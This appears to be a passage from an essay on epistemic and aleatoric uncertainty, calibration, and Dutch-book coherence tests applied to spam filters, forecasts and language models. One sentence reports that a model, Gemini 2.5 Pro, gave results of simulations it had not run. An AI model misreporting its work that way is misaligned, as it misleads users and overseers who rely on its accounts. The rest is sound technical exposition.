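Höltgen gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one causes no loss on a wet day and a loss of 1 unit, for the nuisance, on a dry day. Leaving it at home causes a loss of 3 units on a wet day and none on a dry day. If p is the probability of rain, the expected loss is 1 − p for carrying the umbrella and 3p for leaving it, so a person should carry it whenever p is above 1/4.

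Suppose a woman's probability of rain is 0.4 on both Monday and Tuesday. For Monday, every weather model she trusts gives 0.4. For Tuesday, she trusts two models equally, and one gives 0.1 and the other 0.7. Her expected cost of leaving the umbrella at home on Tuesday is

1/2 × 0.3 + 1/2 × 2.1 = 1.2,

which is the same as 3 × 0.4. Carrying it costs 0.6 on either day. She should carry it on both days, and the disagreement between Tuesday's models makes no difference, because only their average enters the calculation.

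The disagreement does matter if she can phone a meteorologist who knows which model is right. On Tuesday she would leave the umbrella at home if the answer was 0.1 and carry it if the answer was 0.7. Her expected loss would be 0.3 in both cases, so the call would reduce her loss by 0.3 on average. On Monday the call would not reduce her expected loss.

Under Walley's theory, the disagreement can affect even an immediate choice. If the woman's probability of rain on Tuesday ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, the range includes values on both sides of 1/4, so she prefers neither option. If she then chooses by the worst case, she will carry the umbrella, because her expected loss is at most 0.9 with it and could be as high as 2.1 without it.

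### Which example to label

In *active learning*, a program selects examples for people to label next. Suppose a spam filter gives two emails each a 0.5 probability of being spam. The first is a newsletter that half its recipients want, and every plausible model gives it 0.5. The second has an unfamiliar format, and half the plausible models give it 0.9 and the other half 0.1.

| Email | Entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Prediction for a similar email after the label "spam" |
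|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar format | 1 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

Models that gave the second email a 0.9 probability of being spam have a total weight of 1/2. If someone labels that email as spam, Bayes' rule raises their weight to 0.9, and the filter's prediction for a similar email becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A label for the newsletter would change nothing, so only the second email is worth labelling, which the predicted probabilities alone do not show.

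In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues report that programs learned better when they chose examples by information gain than when they chose by entropy. Entropy was the better estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty in those experiments, but information gain probably worked better because the choice of a single label depends only on short-run learning. Information about a model's parameters can still be useless, for instance if it concerns emails in a language that none of the filter's users read. The paper notes that choosing examples for what they reveal about the predictions of interest can work better still.

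### When to abstain

A program can often use the predicted probability alone to decide whether to abstain. If a wrong guess has a loss of 1 and passing an email to a person has a loss of 0.2, the filter should pass on every email with a probability of spam between 0.2 and 0.8, including both emails above. But the probability does not show whether the person will do better. Someone who knows the unfamiliar format could classify the second email, but nobody can tell from the newsletter alone whether its recipient wants it.

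Researchers also hope that disagreement between models will reveal inputs unlike the training data. Verma's *A Relativistic Perspective of Uncertainty in Machine Learning* explains how this can fail. If an ensemble trained on handwritten digits is shown a picture of a shirt, all its networks might confidently classify the shirt as a 3, because they can only choose between digits. Verma concludes that disagreement is a reason to distrust a prediction, but that its absence doesn't make the prediction trustworthy. Such estimates can still help, as Manchingal and colleagues' tests of set-based models suggest.

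### A single election

A person can name a price for a ticket that pays €1 if the challenger wins an election, even though the election happens only once. The vote count will determine whether the ticket pays. Dividing her uncertainty about the result into reducible and irreducible parts takes more work.

Suppose her distribution for the challenger's lead is bell-shaped, with a mean of 1 percentage point and a standard deviation of 5 points. Her probability that he wins is then about 0.58. In her model, the variance of 25 comes from three independent sources: 4 from the limited size of the polls, 5 from errors shared by all the pollsters, and 16 from voters who may change their minds before election day. The table shows how much of her uncertainty different kinds of information would remove on average. The last column uses de Finetti's squared penalty for her probability that the challenger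 wins.

| Further information | Share of the variance of the lead | Share of the expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited polls today, using the same methods | 16% | 10% |
| What every voter intends today | 36% | 23% |
| How every voter will vote | 100% | 100% |

Her fair price for the ticket today is €0.58 whichever row she has in mind. The reducible share, however, depends on what information she could get, whether she wants to predict the lead or the winner, and her model. For example, a forecaster who overlooks the pollsters' shared errors and attributes all 9 points of polling variance to small samples would expect more polls to remove 36% of the variance instead of 16%.

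### Chatbots that can ask or search

In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about a model's parameters. But a large language model can also reduce its uncertainty without any change to its parameters, by asking the user a question or searching the web. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, propose to call uncertainty epistemic if any available experiment can reduce it. In their broad sense, an experiment can be a clarifying question, a search or a change to the prompt. If Y is the answer to a request x, and C is the unknown result of the experiment, the reducible part is

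H(Y given x) − E H(Y given x, C).

This is the information-gain formula again, with C in place of the parameter θ.

Suppose a chatbot gives equal probability to two possible answers to each of these questions.

| Question | Bits removed by asking the user to clarify | Bits removed by searching |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Georgia? | 1 | 0 |
| Which team won last night's final? | 0 | 1 |
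| Will this fair coin land heads? | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one user asks a chatbot for the capital of Georgia, and another asks who won a final. The first may mean the country, whose capital is Tbilisi, or the American state, whose capital is Atlanta. For the second, the chatbot knows which teams played but not which won. If the two possible answers are equally likely in each case, the total uncertainty is 1 bit both times, so the chatbot cannot tell from the total whether to ask the user what they meant or look up the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues complain that most research on language models estimates only this total and uses it to accept or reject answers.

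They also find confusion in earlier work. A 2024 method by Hou and colleagues measured how much clarification would reduce uncertainty and detected ambiguous questions better than total uncertainty did. But Hou and colleagues called the reducible part aleatoric because it came from the input, even though they suggested that the chatbot could reduce it by asking the user.

The new definition avoids this contradiction. It also implies that giving a chatbot a search tool can increase its epistemic uncertainty without changing the probability of any of its answers. That makes sense if the aim is to decide what to do next, but the amount of uncertainty then depends on the chatbot's tools as well as its ignorance.

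A chatbot also has to predict what clarifications a user might give. If those predictions leave out the country of Georgia, it will be confident in Atlanta and won't ask which Georgia the user means. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept that ambiguity depends on the interpreter, here the model, so the definition doesn't guard against misunderstandings that the model shows no sign of.

Choosing a good question also depends on having good degrees of belief. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had language models identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, and an invented type of protein by choosing experiments. They compared the models with a program that used exact Bayesian updating to revise its probabilities and choose its next step. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models ended up giving the right answer a lower probability than the program did, with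 average gaps of more than 30 percentage points. With reasoning, one of the models, Gemma 4 31B, matched the program on the simpler protein task. On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it had not run. It matched the program when it could run code.

### Looking for Dutch books

If a chatbot gives an event a probability of 0.6, that number is not obviously a degree of belief. Researchers can still treat such numbers as betting prices and look for a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss for anyone who accepts them at those prices. This test does not require knowing the outcomes, so it can be applied to forecasts about events years away.

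Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a model that assigns both main American parties a 60% probability of winning the same presidential election. They generated groups of related questions, asked a model each question separately, and applied ten checks. One check requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1, and another tests the multiplication rule for conditional probabilities.

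They score each failure by the profit a trader could guarantee against a market that starts at the model's prices and adjusts them as the trader buys. If the model gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the score is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The score is about 0.01 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, which is the threshold Paleka and colleagues use for failing a check. It is about 0.06 for 0.89 and 0.01. Both sums differ from 1 by 0.1, but the score penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

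On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the checks on opposites and 56% of the checks that only reworded a question. Across the models, those with less consistent forecasts also tended to be less accurate. The correlation between the combined arbitrage score and the Brier score was 0.62 for the website questions and 0.49 for questions based on news articles. The correlations were stronger for the check on conditional probabilities, at 0.92 and 0.71, while those for the check on opposites were 0.60 and −0.36.

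Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove opportunities for arbitrage. This made it more consistent on the checks they had targeted, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks. They point out that a forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question. Consistency and accuracy are probably correlated largely because stronger models tend to be better at both.

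Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events concerning the next day's return, each in a separate session. In one especially incoherent case, a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to one or the other. An opponent who buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two events and sells a third of a ticket on the last is certain to gain

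(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 ≈ 0.011

per unit staked. Andrews and Sarkar find the largest such profit by linear programming, which checks all 14 answers together. The profit also equals the smallest change that would make the answers coherent, measured by the answer that has to change most. Here no answer needs to change by more than about 1.1 percentage points.

The average profit over 100 combinations of stock and day ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models again tended to be more accurate.

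GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the person asking added irrelevant remarks, such as that he had had coffee or that his phone battery was at 70%. Its incoherence rose most when he expressed optimism or said that his gut feeling was about 70%. Random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence, since 95% of the model's answers were identical when Andrews and Sarkar asked the same question five times. But the incoherence almost disappeared when they put all 14 questions in one prompt.

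Filbry and colleagues found a similar pattern with questions about politics, technology and other current affairs. In separate chats, three models broke basic rules of probability in more than half of cases for nearly every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30.

Whether to call such a model incoherent depends on what counts as one bettor. De Finetti's bettor can compare all her prices before anyone bets against her, whereas a chatbot cannot see its answers from other sessions. Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026) had already proposed this kind of test, and it recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether its answers in different roles should agree. A single conversation therefore seems the fairest unit for judging whether a model can follow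 the rules. But users ask their questions in separate conversations and get inconsistent prices across them.

A model that passes may only have made its probabilities consistent. De Finetti wanted people to correct their prices in the same way, so this is not in itself an objection. But his bettor must also accept bets at her prices and can lose money, whereas a chatbot loses nothing. Andrews and Sarkar say that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to "true" beliefs. Because people act on a model's stated probabilities, it is reasonable to hold them to the standards for degrees of belief without concluding that the model has beliefs. If a phone battery can change the model's answers, those answers are at best a poor measure of any belief it has.

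### Calibration

*Calibration* compares probabilities with what happens. A forecaster is calibrated in the usual sense if 60% of the events to which she gives a probability of 0.6 occur, and likewise for her other probabilities. Filbry and colleagues call it an "external and orthogonal criterion" to coherence. The forecaster who gave rain 0.9 every day, when it rained on only 30 days in 100, was coherent but badly calibrated. Forecasts can also be calibrated but incoherent, as in this example covering 40 days:

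| Number of days | Probability of rain | Probability of no rain | Rainy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5 |

It rained on 12 of the 20 days for which the forecaster gave rain a probability of 0.6, and on 8 of the 20 for which she gave it 0.4. Her forecasts of dry weather were equally accurate. But on any day in the first row, an opponent could sell her both tickets for €1.20, and she would get back only €1 whatever the weather.

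Höltgen uses a broader definition that can reveal this fault. Predictions are calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of those events that occur. The 20 predictions in the first row add up to 12, but only 10 of the events occurred, since each day was either wet or dry. He shows that predictions must obey the rules of probability to be calibrated on certain combined sets of this kind. Coherence is then a means to calibration, whereas de Finetti treated it as a requirement in its own right.

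Höltgen proposes this as a general account of probability. He argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which turns selected features of a situation into a number. Even the usual probabilities for a die leave out how someone throws it. These numbers are useful if they are calibrated on sets of events that matter equally to the person using them. For example, if the forecast is 0.4 on 100 days, carrying an umbrella on all of them has a total expected loss of 60, and if it rains on 40 of those days, the actual loss is also 60. With calibrated forecasts, a cut-off of 1/4 therefore gives the lowest actual loss of any fixed cut-off, not just the lowest expected loss, and a machine could apply it without having any beliefs.

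A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In an example from Verma, it rains on 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days, and a forecaster gives a 0.5 chance of rain every day. If the seasons are equally long, her forecasts are calibrated over the year, but anyone who follows them will always carry an umbrella, with a loss of 50 per 100 days. Forecasts of 0.8 in summer and 0.2 in winter are also calibrated, and people who follow them can leave the umbrella at home in winter, which reduces the loss to 40.

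Calibration is also less helpful for decisions made only once. Höltgen discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. They presumably based this on women with the same genetic mutation, and a method that used other information might have given another figure. Höltgen thinks she could accept the number as her own risk if she understood that it depended on the method. He argues that good calibration in the past gives some reason to trust a single prediction, but suggests more caution when the stakes are high and there are few similar decisions.

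The election raises the same difficulty, because the forecaster's election forecasts may be calibrated overall while her forecasts about challengers, including this 0.58, are badly calibrated. De Finetti's theory applies directly to the single bet, but coherence only requires her price to be consistent with her other opinions.

### Verma's Sceptic

Verma questions the division of uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric. *A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning*, the 2026 paper version of his argument, proposes two betting tests instead. A forecaster is internally coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book from her prices. She is externally coherent if a gambler called the Sceptic, who bets repeatedly at her prices, cannot exploit them with the information the Sceptic has.

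The forecaster who always says 0.5 may pass the external test against a Sceptic who does not know the season, but not against one who does. Suppose the informed Sceptic spends 60% of her money on rain tickets every summer day, at €0.50 each. Her money grows by a factor of 1.6 on a wet day and shrinks to 0.4 of its value on a dry day. Over ten days, eight of them wet, it grows by a factor of

1.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 6.9.

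The forecaster is therefore reliable only relative to what the Sceptic knows. The test does not require a true probability of rain, so it would have suited de Finetti.

Verma's case against measuring epistemic uncertainty is weaker. He argues that a program cannot calculate its distance from the truth without being given the truth. This is a good objection to a measure that uses the actual distance, but a program can calculate an expected distance, such as information gain, by averaging over the possibilities in its model.

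Verma also describes an epistemically uncertain forecaster as having two fair prices for the same ticket. If these are €0.40 and €0.60, an opponent can buy the ticket from her at the lower price and sell it back at the higher one, so she loses €0.20. Verma concludes that classical probability gives her a reason to hide her uncertainty by stating a single number. But Walley's bettor would avoid the loss by buying at €0.40 and selling at €0.60. Someone with a single price can also have epistemic uncertainty, as in the example of the untested coin.

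A forecaster may pass the external test only because the Sceptic is too weak. Verma compares this to pseudorandom numbers. A short program can produce binary digits that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. A forecaster who gives each digit a 0.5 probability of being 1 would pass against every efficient Sceptic, although anyone who knew the program and its starting value could predict every digit. Verma worries that large models may pass current benchmarks for a similar reason.

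### The case for keeping the categories

The critics are right that the terms are vague, and *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* says that neither has a precise definition. But someone deciding which email to label needs to know which prediction the label could improve, before any outcome is available for a Sceptic to bet on. Coherence and calibration cannot provide this information. The spam filter's two predictions of 0.5 can both be coherent, and both can be calibrated if half of the emails of each kind are spam.

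The critics of the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty still use it for some purposes. Verma accepts that epistemic uncertainty is useful for active learning. Bickford Smith and colleagues want to drop the two terms, but they still separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty.

They also mention a use in choosing between models. Suppose two programs each misread 20% of medical scans. One has learned from only a few hundred scans, the other from a million, and the second makes its mistakes on scans that experts cannot read either. A hospital that can pay for 10,000 more labelled scans should probably use them to train the first program, even if both programs are equally well calibrated today. A sharper scanner might make the second program's errors reducible too.
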